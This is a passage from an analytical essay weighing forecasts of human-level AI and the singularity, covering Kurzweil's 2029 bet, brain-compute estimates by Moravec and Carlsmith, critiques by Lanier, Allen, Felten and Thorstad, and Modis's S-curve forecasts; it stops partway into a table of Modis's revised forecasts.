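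### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast takes its clearest form in a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece. AI models have already passed easier versions. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Fooling a determined judge for two hours is much harder, but Kurzweil has three years left and now looks more likely than not to win.

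Kurzweil has also made the far stronger claim that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. AI models already handle long software tasks, so it seems plausible that they could do a large part of desk work by then. But "everything" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, where the forecast seems less plausible.

Kurzweil's predicted date has held up much better than his predicted route to AI. In 2006 he expected scientists to understand how all of the brain's several hundred regions work within about twenty years, and to build AI from those principles. That time has passed, and neuroscience is nowhere near that point. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. Today's language models came mainly from training large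 neural networks on text. Kurzweil had also mentioned this route, writing in 2001 that computers would one day read all the world's literature, but he considered copying the brain more compelling.

In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under the title *The Singularity has been postponed*, and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The joke does not fit Kurzweil's own forecast for human-level AI, which has stayed at 2029 since 1999.

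## Dating human-level AI from the computing power of the brain

Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 partly because he expected affordable computers to match the brain before then. Other forecasters have used the same method. They estimate how many operations per second it takes to do what a brain does, extend the trend in the price of computing, and read off the year when a machine of a given price gets there. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, points out that the forecaster must also assume how much anyone would pay for such a machine. If R is the number of operations per second required, P is the number that the chosen budget buys today, and d is the doubling time of computing per dollar, the wait is

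d × log₂(R/P)

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of R, so even large errors in R move it fairly little. If R is ten times too low, the forecast is early by about 3.3 doubling times (log₂10). Critics have therefore focused less on the size of R than on whether computing power measures intelligence at all.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

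The last step, scaling by volume, is shaky. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead multiplies by only 1,000 and gives 10¹². This matches his first estimate, from the 1970s, which he reached by comparing switching operations in brains and circuits. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that people thought even this figure horribly pessimistic, because AI researchers had been using computers a million times slower for twenty years.

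Moravec checked the higher figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at about a thirtieth of the speed he had estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain used its computing power at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, but had no independent evidence for that fraction. Better software also changed the comparison by reducing the number of positions a program needed to examine. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining about 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

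In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One method starts from the signals that cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another method starts from the brain's power use, about 20 watts. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The brain therefore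 cannot perform more operations a second than that if each one erases at least a bit.

Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. That software may be very hard to create. A more efficient method than the brain's could need less computing power.

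### Reading off the date

According to Carlsmith, a data-centre chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second cost around $10,000 in 2020, so $1,000 bought 10¹³ operations per second. The table extends that price using two doubling times for computing per dollar: one year, as Moravec and Kurzweil both believed around 2000, and about 1.7 years, the recent figure for AI chips.

| Operations per second required | Doublings after 2020 | Date for $1,000, doubling every year | Date for $1,000, doubling every 1.7 years |
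|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | 3.3 | 2023 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.6 | 2027 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 13.3 | 2033 | 2043 |
| 10²¹ | 26.6 | 2047 | 2065 |

A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the date by about three years at the faster rate and between five and six at the slower one. That is small for a forecast made decades ahead, but Carlsmith's main range covers four powers of ten, or 23 years at the slower rate. The budget matters just as much. Someone who spends $1 million instead of $1,000 reaches the computing power in any row of the table ten doublings earlier.

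Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He wrote that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. But someone might, because, as he explained in the same article, a maker can train a robot once on a large computer and then copy the result into any number of cheap machines. AI companies now spend far more than $20 million training a single model because they can sell its services to many millions of people.

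His forecast that cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s came true. Consumer graphics cards cost less per operation than the chip in the table, and cards under $1,000 passed that figure early in the decade, if simple low-precision arithmetic counts. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith considered probably enough. Reaching these speeds did not produce a machine that could do everything a person can.

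One reason is that training a model takes much more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to learn how. For a person, the comparable figure might be everything the brain computes in thirty years of learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the total is 10²⁴. By this measure too, computers were powerful enough before AI reached human level. Meta used almost 40 times that total to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the model could not do most of what an educated thirty-year-old can.

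### Whether faster hardware brings better software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) objected to the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of software along with its speed. Before machines can design their own successors, somebody must write the first program that can do it, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. Real computers fail for reasons that engineers cannot always find, and old code is hard to replace once other programs depend on it. Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of its nature. He doubted that computing power would grow fast enough under Moore's law to overcome the problem without new ideas that nobody could foresee.

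Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and argued that software was also improving exponentially. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and could not recognize continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program could recognize continuous speech with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years.

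That rate does not help Kurzweil's case much, because it would make programmers about 25 times as productive between 2001 and 2029, while computing power that doubled every year would grow about 270-million-fold. If people had to write a human-level mind by hand, the software would fall further behind the hardware each year. Kurzweil answered that they could copy the brain's methods and use self-organising programs, such as neural networks, whose behaviour their designers do not specify in detail.

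Moravec had given a better argument three years earlier. He observed that AI programs tended to improve as soon as researchers got faster machines. With a million instructions per second, a vision program could follow a white line, and with 100 million it could follow a road. Faster machines also changed how people made the programs. Early software for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million instructions per second, programs could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples.

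AI has since developed much as Moravec described. Programmers write a fairly short learning procedure, and training uses computing power and data to produce a system that nobody could have written directly. New methods also mattered, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Lanier was right that people would not write such software by hand. But he dismissed the idea that computers would somehow become smart on their own as wishful thinking, and something close to that happened. His complaint about reliability has proved more accurate than that dismissal.

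### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the plan to copy the brain in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require scientific progress to speed up enormously, and Allen and Greaves thought it was more likely to slow down.

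They called the reason the "complexity brake". As researchers learn more about a natural system, each new advance requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, quotes their remark that progress in neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research is irregular, with unpredictable breakthroughs. Kurzweil's model has no such brake. If the knowledge gained from each unit of computing falls in proportion to what people already know, constant spending produces linear rather than exponential growth.

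The Al Fin blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves, who had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe a gas accurately although nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He argued that the overall trend in technology is likewise predictable even though individual projects are not. However, physicists can derive the gas laws from the behaviour of many molecules, and no such derivation exists for technology. The price of computing has followed a fairly steady trend, but Kurzweil had no comparable measure of how well people understand the brain.

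Kurzweil's second argument was that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome contains it. In his reply to Lanier, he put the genome at 800 million bytes, or about 23 million with repetition removed, which was smaller than Microsoft Word. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. It must instead encode patterns that repeat many times and are then adjusted by experience.

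The biologist PZ Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, had already criticized this reasoning. The genome starts a process, and later interactions among cells add information at each stage, so the size of the genome doesn't limit how complex the result can be. Myers compared the reasoning to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

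The objection defeats Kurzweil's claim if he meant that a small genome makes the finished brain easy to understand. But the genome does show that a compact design can produce an enormously complicated system by learning, and so do AI models. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers can read all those numbers and still cannot fully explain how the model works. This is a kind of complexity brake, but it did not stop them from building the model.

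Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, made that point against Allen at the time, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind, which has not led to human-level AI either. Today's AI came from another route that Allen and Greaves considered, building something from scratch. They were right that neuroscience would progress slowly, but wrong to think that AI would have to wait for it.

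### Intelligence apart from body, tools and society

A single date for human-level AI also assumes that one quantity underlies ability at every task, but Moravec's estimates of human computing power depend heavily on the task. He estimated the whole brain's power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but rated people at less than one instruction per second when they do general-purpose calculation, as a computer does. By the second measure, computers overtook people in the 1940s.

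The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people handle everyday situations through know-how that comes from having a body, needs and a place in a culture, and that no set of explicit rules could capture it. He was criticizing programs that followed such rules, and they largely failed at everyday understanding. Neural networks, however, can learn patterns that nobody has turned into rules, and they can learn a surprising amount of human know-how from text alone. Dreyfus's argument is stronger for physical work, because less of a plumber's or a nurse's skill is written down.

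In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to rank ants, people and machines on a single scale. This is a good reason to distrust a single date for human-level AI, but a weaker reason to expect little change, since a machine could be poor at many things and still excel at those that matter most for building better AI, such as programming. In an earlier essay, *Thinkism* (2008), he argued that thought alone cannot cure diseases, because experiments on living bodies take time however clever the experimenter is. How much this slows progress varies by field, since some work, such as proving theorems, needs no laboratory.

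In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet added that much of what seems to be individual intelligence belongs to civilisation, since a person who grew up without language, tools or other people would achieve very little. The argument works well against an isolated brain, but less well against a model that has trained on much of civilisation's writing and can use its software.

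Chollet also proposed a definition of intelligence that separates it from skill. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, summarises this definition as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million practice games to master Go. By Chollet's definition, it may be less intelligent than a beginner who becomes a decent player after a few hundred games, even though it would beat that person every time.

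To test this ability, Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC, on which language models did poorly for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on them within the contest's spending limit, and 88% with 172 times as much computation. A model could now solve most of the puzzles, but each doubling of computation had raised the score by less than two percentage points on average.

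### Linear gains from exponential hardware

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, considered this pattern typical. He made his case in 2018 in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he estimated that computing power had doubled every 18 months for fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. Yet the ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year.

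Chess officials use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference D between two ratings. The stronger player should collect a share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 100 points means 64%. Some readers told Felten that a linear rise in Elo really represents exponential improvement. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that one can convert ratings to an exponential scale, which he called ExpElo, without changing any prediction. The table does this by raising 10 to the power of the rating gain divided by 400. It follows a program that gains 50 points a year while computing power doubles every 18 months.

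| Year | Computing power | Gain in Elo rating | Strength on an exponential scale | Expected score against the year-0 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 18 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 320 | 99.7% |
| 30 | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 5,600 | 99.98% |

The same program improves linearly in the third column and exponentially in the fourth. It follows the upper half of an S-curve in the last column, where it has almost reached the ceiling.

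Felten considered Elo the natural scale because officials had chosen it to rate people long before anyone used it in arguments about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. One reader answered that games only show which of two players is better, so any measure of the gap between them is arbitrary. The reader has a point, but strength grew less than proportionally to computing power on the exponential scale too. Strength increased 5,600-fold while computing power increased a million-fold, and better algorithms accounted for part of the gain in strength.

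The relevant measure of a self-improving machine is how fast it can design a better successor. Felten showed that if this speed rises only with the logarithm of the machine's intelligence, intelligence after time T grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. If the speed is proportional to intelligence, growth is exponential. He found the logarithmic case very plausible but wrote that nobody knows which is right, and chess ratings cannot settle the question.

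Felten also predicted a ceiling on ratings, because no player can do better than the best move in every position. Research by the computer scientist Ken Regan suggested that perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3,600. A player that makes one mistake every two games plays perfectly in half its games and earns half the points in those, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent and is at most about 200 points weaker. In 2018 the program Stockfish was rated around 3,400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps 3,500, so Felten expected growth to flatten within a few years.

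He was roughly right. By the mid-2020s the CCRL rating list had Stockfish at around 3,640, slightly above the supposed ceiling, although different lists are not fully comparable. Gains had slowed, and the best programs drew so often that organisers made them start from unbalanced positions. But linear progress had taken programs past every human player well before the ceiling mattered. In 2018 they were already more than 500 rating points above the human champion, a gap that gives an expected score of about 96%.

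Thorstad extended the argument beyond chess. A post about his paper, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, lists Go, protein folding and predictions of weather and oil reserves as other areas where exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. He adds that the number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, so anyone who equates computing power with intelligence would have to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a strong objection to equating the two, but it does not show that further growth in computing power has little value. As a reader of the summary replied, cheaper computing also increases the supply of AI labour, however intelligence is measured.

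Language models illustrate both sides. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that ten times as much training computation, used well, reduced a model's loss (a measure of its errors in predicting text) by only about 11%. Yet modest reductions in loss accompanied large gains in ability. OpenAI's GPT-2 could sustain a few coherent paragraphs in 2019, and GPT-4 passed professional exams in 2023.

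### What AI could do by late 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI did not need a theory of the brain. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs step by step, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that solved the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) by Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

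OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, shows what large amounts of computing can achieve. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. It also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but the company denies having seen that work.

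Allen and Greaves had thought that such software would first require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. These results contradict them for mathematics, but mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which gives a model exact feedback, and the work requires no body or experiments.

Paid work is a broader test. It also avoids a problem Lanier saw in the Turing test, that a computer may pass because people have lowered their standards, as when they borrow money they do not need to get a better rating from credit-rating software. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*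 (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The choice of scale matters here as much as in chess. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, while the failure rate fell by only two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. If each project were a game against a fixed opponent, the gain would be about 575 Elo points, more than chess programs typically gained in a decade. Progress was very fast by all these measures, but a client would still have been better off with the professional in most cases. The index also excludes work that cannot be delivered online.

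In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam consists of questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A lack of computing power probably doesn't explain the errors, because Moravec estimated that a billion instructions per second would match the retina, and a single modern AI chip performs about a million times as many operations.

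## Modis's S-curve forecasts

Kurzweil and Moravec argued with their critics about what an exponential trend in computing would bring. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecasting consultant, disputes the exponential trend itself. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. His standard example is a rabbit population in a fenced field, whose growth slows as the rabbits run out of room. Modis has applied this rule to oil production, epidemics, Microsoft's revenue and Mozart's career. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to data.

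### How far away the ceiling is

Modis tries to work out how much growth remains when a trend still looks exponential. He starts from the S-curve

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, a is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and X is close to the exponential

E = M × e^(a(t − t₀))

Let p be the share of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached, so that X = pM. Rearranging the first equation gives e^(a(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p). Therefore E/X = 1/(1 − p), and the exponential exceeds the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value.

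| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential exceeds S-curve by | Ceiling, as a multiple of the current level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

(Modis describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but his figures are fractions of the S-curve's current value.)

In Modis's view, nobody could overlook a 15% gap between an S-curve and the corresponding exponential. A trend that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling must be at least 7.7 times the current level. If the gap is too small to see, the ceiling could be 20 or even a million times the current level.

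Even the lower bound is too high in practice, because forecasters don't know the exact exponential from which the S-curve departs. They have to fit one to the data, and a slightly slower exponential fits part of the bend. In Modis's own example, total US oil production, an exponential fitted about as well as the S-curve until 1951. The S-curve's ceiling was then only about five times its current level.

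Modis bases his upper bound on the separate premise that a process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about 10% of its final size. He compares a process below that threshold to a seedling that a rabbit could still eat. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he combines the two bounds and concludes that any trend that seems about to explode has only seven to ten times its present size left to grow.

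Two of his three examples break the 10% rule. By his account, oil had reached only 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport, and population had reached 8% when its explosion began in the mid-nineteenth century. He therefore widened the factor to 14. Computer chips break the rule by much more. Intel's Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors, less than 0.01% of the 92 billion in Apple's M3 Max of 2023. Personal computers already mattered in 1997, though the 10% rule implies that they could not have.

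### Why a high correlation proves little

Modis also accused Kurzweil of careless curve fitting. Kurzweil had drawn a straight band through US economic output on a logarithmic plot and reported a correlation close to 1. Modis replied that two straight lines, one almost vertical and the other almost horizontal, also have a correlation of 1, though neither describes the other well.

The objection is sound, although the example is a little unfair because a line fitted to the data would not be so far off. The growth rate of the earlier logistic curve with a ceiling of 500 falls by a third in fifty years, yet a straight line fitted to the curve's logarithm at ten-year intervals has a squared correlation of 0.997. The bend that separates an S-curve from an exponential therefore barely lowers the correlation.

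Modis prefers to measure fit by chi-square, which divides each miss by the expected error, squares the results and adds them up. For US output, the logistic curve scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250, so he called the logistic three times better. But both curves fit poorly, since a curve that fits within the expected errors has a score about equal to the number of data points, which would be roughly eighty here if the figures are yearly.

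### S-curves inside S-curves

Kurzweil argues that growth stays exponential because new technologies succeed old ones. Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but says a larger S-curve contains the whole series and also levels off. He calls this the fractal aspect of growth.

In Modis's construction, the small S-curves near the middle of the large one are the tallest and last longest. Towards the end they are lower and don't last as long. A technology at 80% of its overall ceiling has generations 41% as long as the longest one, and at 87% they are 30% as long. Modis imagines a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before. The worker could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

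Kurzweil would conclude the opposite, because in his theory ever shorter intervals between new methods mean that progress is speeding up. Telling the two interpretations apart requires measuring how much each generation adds, which product names do not show.

Modis applied his table to the Windows operating system, again looking only at timing. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor, and the two versions after it had lasted a little more than half as long. He inferred that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

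Modis also expects a lull between one S-curve and the next, during which society can adjust. Lulls occur, but the mathematics does not require them, as the example of computer chips showed.

The publisher printed replies from Kurzweil and Vinge with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Kurzweil objected that car accidents, AIDS and economic output are not information technologies, and that the number of internet users obviously has a limit. He wanted Modis to test the computing power that a dollar buys, and calculated that a trillionfold improvement was still physically possible. His objection is fair for most of Modis's examples, but his claim that improvement in computing power per dollar was speeding up has not held.

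In reply to Modis, Vinge asked what level of computing and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would reach it. An S-curve rules out a Singularity only if its ceiling is below that level, which Modis did not estimate.

### What early data reveal about a ceiling

Modis studied how accurately an S-curve fitted to partial data predicts the final ceiling. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), he and Alain Debecker used a computer to generate S-curves, add random errors, remove the later part and fit new curves to the rest, about 35,000 times. If the data covered at least half of the S-curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling was within 20% of the true one in 90% of cases.

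Errors in a fitted S-curve grow quickly when the data cover less of the curve. Modis fitted one to world population from the year 0 to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. Even the bottom of that range is more than forty times the peak population that demographers now project. He wrote that population had reached 23% of this ceiling, but six billion people are only 0.3% of it. His fit to the twentieth century alone levels off at a small fraction of 1.75 trillion, so the ceiling depends on how much history the forecaster includes. Modis suggests that later S-curves could carry population from the lower ceiling to the higher one.

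The rule of thumb has a more basic weakness. A forecaster who does not know the ceiling cannot know whether the data cover half of the curve. The simulations also assumed that the true curve was logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed what can happen when it is not. They considered a quantity y that grows at the rate

dy/dt = min(1, 2 − 2y/L) × y

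where L is the ceiling. Until y reaches L/2, the first factor is exactly 1 and growth is purely exponential. Perfect measurements of that period would contain no information about L. Real growth need not follow this rule, but a technology may well spread exponentially among enthusiasts and then meet a public that behaves differently.

Sandberg and colleagues also fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. Until the epidemic began to slow, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast. Anyone who fits an S-curve to a growing quantity is therefore likely to conclude that its growth is about to slow.

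In 2007 Modis warned of a similar bias, in which fitting programs tend to make the ceiling too low. He said he usually ran several fits and kept the highest ceiling "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He called this bad luck and noted that it lay within the expected error, which is true if the forecast is considered on its own.

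In a passage from his 1992 book, which the blog post *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021) reproduces, Modis wrote that when data depart from natural growth, the fault must lie in how someone used the model and not in the model itself. By that reasoning, a failed forecast can count against the forecasts but not against the claim that every exponential is an S-curve.

### How the 2012 forecasts turned out

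| Quantity | Forecast in the 2012 chapter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total US oil production | Levels off at roughly 215 billion barrels | About 250 billion by the end of 2024 |
| Transistors per processor | At most eight times more, or about 25 billion | 92 billion in Apple's M3 Max (2023) |
| Internet use in the United States | Ceiling of 72% already reached | Over 90% |
| Internet use in the EU | Not much above 67% | Over 90% |
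| Internet use elsewhere | Ceiling of 33% within ten years | About 65% in 2024 |
| US economic growth | Slows progressively from 2013 | 1.8% a year in the decade to 2013, 2.4% in the next |

The oil ceiling follows from Modis's statement that the about 43 billion barrels produced up to 1951 were around 20% of the total. Apple's chip has eight times as many transistors as Intel's Poulson, the 2012 processor with 3.1 billion transistors that Modis took as evidence for the S-curve. The comparison somewhat favors Apple's chip because it also contains a graphics processor, but the difference is large.

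All six forecasts were too low. Oil is the most instructive case because the data seemed to cover more than nine-tenths of the curve. Production had peaked in 1970, as the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted in 1956, and had fallen for most of the next four decades. Then companies began combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to reach oil in shale, and output rose from 5.7 million barrels a day in 2011 to 13.2 million in 2024, well above the old peak. Modis could describe shale as a new S-curve, but an accurate forecast in 2012 required knowing that it was coming and how large it would be.

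Cheap mobile phones helped raise the share of the world's people online from about 29% in 2010 to about 60% in 2020. Modis had instead expected about a decade of slow growth between S-curves while poorer countries built infrastructure.

Modis was partly right about the economy. Growth since 2013 has been slower than in the second half of the twentieth century, so a constant exponential does not fit the whole record. But his S-curve had its midpoint around 2013, after which the economy should have grown by a smaller amount each year. Instead, it grew by a considerably larger amount in the following decade than in the previous one, which included the financial crisis.

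Modis's best forecast in the chapter was an older one about AIDS. He used data up to 1988, when some people feared that the disease would spread without limit, to predict that it would level off at 2.3% of all American deaths in the 1990s. Its share of deaths peaked at about that level around 1995. New drugs then sharply reduced the number of AIDS deaths, a decline that the S-curve had not included.

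Modis used AIDS and car accidents to argue that society restrains dangerous trends without anyone planning it. The American road death rate had stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years, despite enormous changes in cars, roads and laws, but then fell to about 12 by 2023. Modis attributed the fall to travellers switching to aeroplanes, but Americans drove about twice as far in 2023 as in 1980. Safer cars and roads had lowered a level that he took for a natural balance. Such cases give little reason to expect society to restrain other technologies automatically.

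### The canonical milestones

Modis's broadest forecast concerns the overall pace of change. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil later used these data for his own chart. Modis sorted the 302 events into periods that get longer further back in time, choosing them so that each contained one cluster. The clusters gave him 28 "canonical milestones". This method itself produces some of the regular spacing he later found, because one milestone per period already gives fairly even steps on a logarithmic scale.

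He then needed a measure of how much each milestone changed the world. He defined

importance = change in complexity × time until the next milestone

and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The change that a milestone brings is then I/ΔT, where I is the common importance and ΔT is the time until the next one. A milestone that soon has a successor counts as a large change. The measure therefore contains nothing but the spacing of events, and a truly exceptional invention would not stand out unless another milestone followed quickly.

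Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the list instead of its date. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell curve of progress that belongs to an S-curve. He reported a confidence level of 70% for the bell curve and 30% for the exponential. Each percentage is the chance that random errors alone would produce a misfit at least as large as the one he found, not the probability that the curve is right. Neither percentage is low enough to reject its curve.

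The bell curve, with one extra constant, reduced chi-square from 28.3 to 20.2, which would be fairly strong evidence for it if the error estimates were reliable. But the comparison depends on the latest milestones, where the curves separate. Of the lists by other people, only the astronomer Carl Sagan's covered the twentieth century, so Modis added a list of his own to fill the gap. Several recent milestones had a single entry, and he assigned them the average error. In 2012 Modis himself called the better fit a weak argument. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also notes that the data could show either the first half of a logistic curve or a series of events that ends in a singularity.

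Modis's bell curve peaked just before the 28th milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. He put the peak at about 1990. On this model, the pace of change had already reached its maximum, and later milestones would arrive further and further apart. Because the curve is symmetrical, he also concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life and has another 15 billion years to go, though 28 events from Earth's history and cosmic past are limited evidence for a claim about the whole universe.

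### The exponential that ran out of time

The rival fit looked absurd to Modis. Each gap between milestones was less than half as long as the one before (13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on). The gaps add up to about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would arrive within one generation. Modis called the fit exponential because the change per milestone grows by a constant factor, but in calendar time it is hyperbolic, like Kurzweil's countdown chart.

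In 2002 Modis counted the 25 years from 2000, which put the end in 2025. The summary of his 2012 chapter also gives that year, stating that the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century. But in the chapter he counted from 1995, the date of the last milestone, so the series reached infinity around 2022 or 2023 and gave no prediction for 2025.

Either way, the series failed, as Modis noted in a later update of the 2002 paper: milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he had seen none. Others might disagree about individual dates, since the iPhone went on sale in 2007, almost exactly when a milestone was due. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate, but that year researchers showed that the CRISPR system could cut DNA at chosen places, and a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But no choice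 of events could supply infinitely many milestones, so Modis was right to reject the series.

His rejection does not count against ordinary exponential growth or Kurzweil's forecast for computing power, neither of which reaches infinity.

### AI arrives ten years early

Modis has revised his own forecast several times.

| Published | Peak of change | Next milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About 1990 | 2038, 2083, 2152 |
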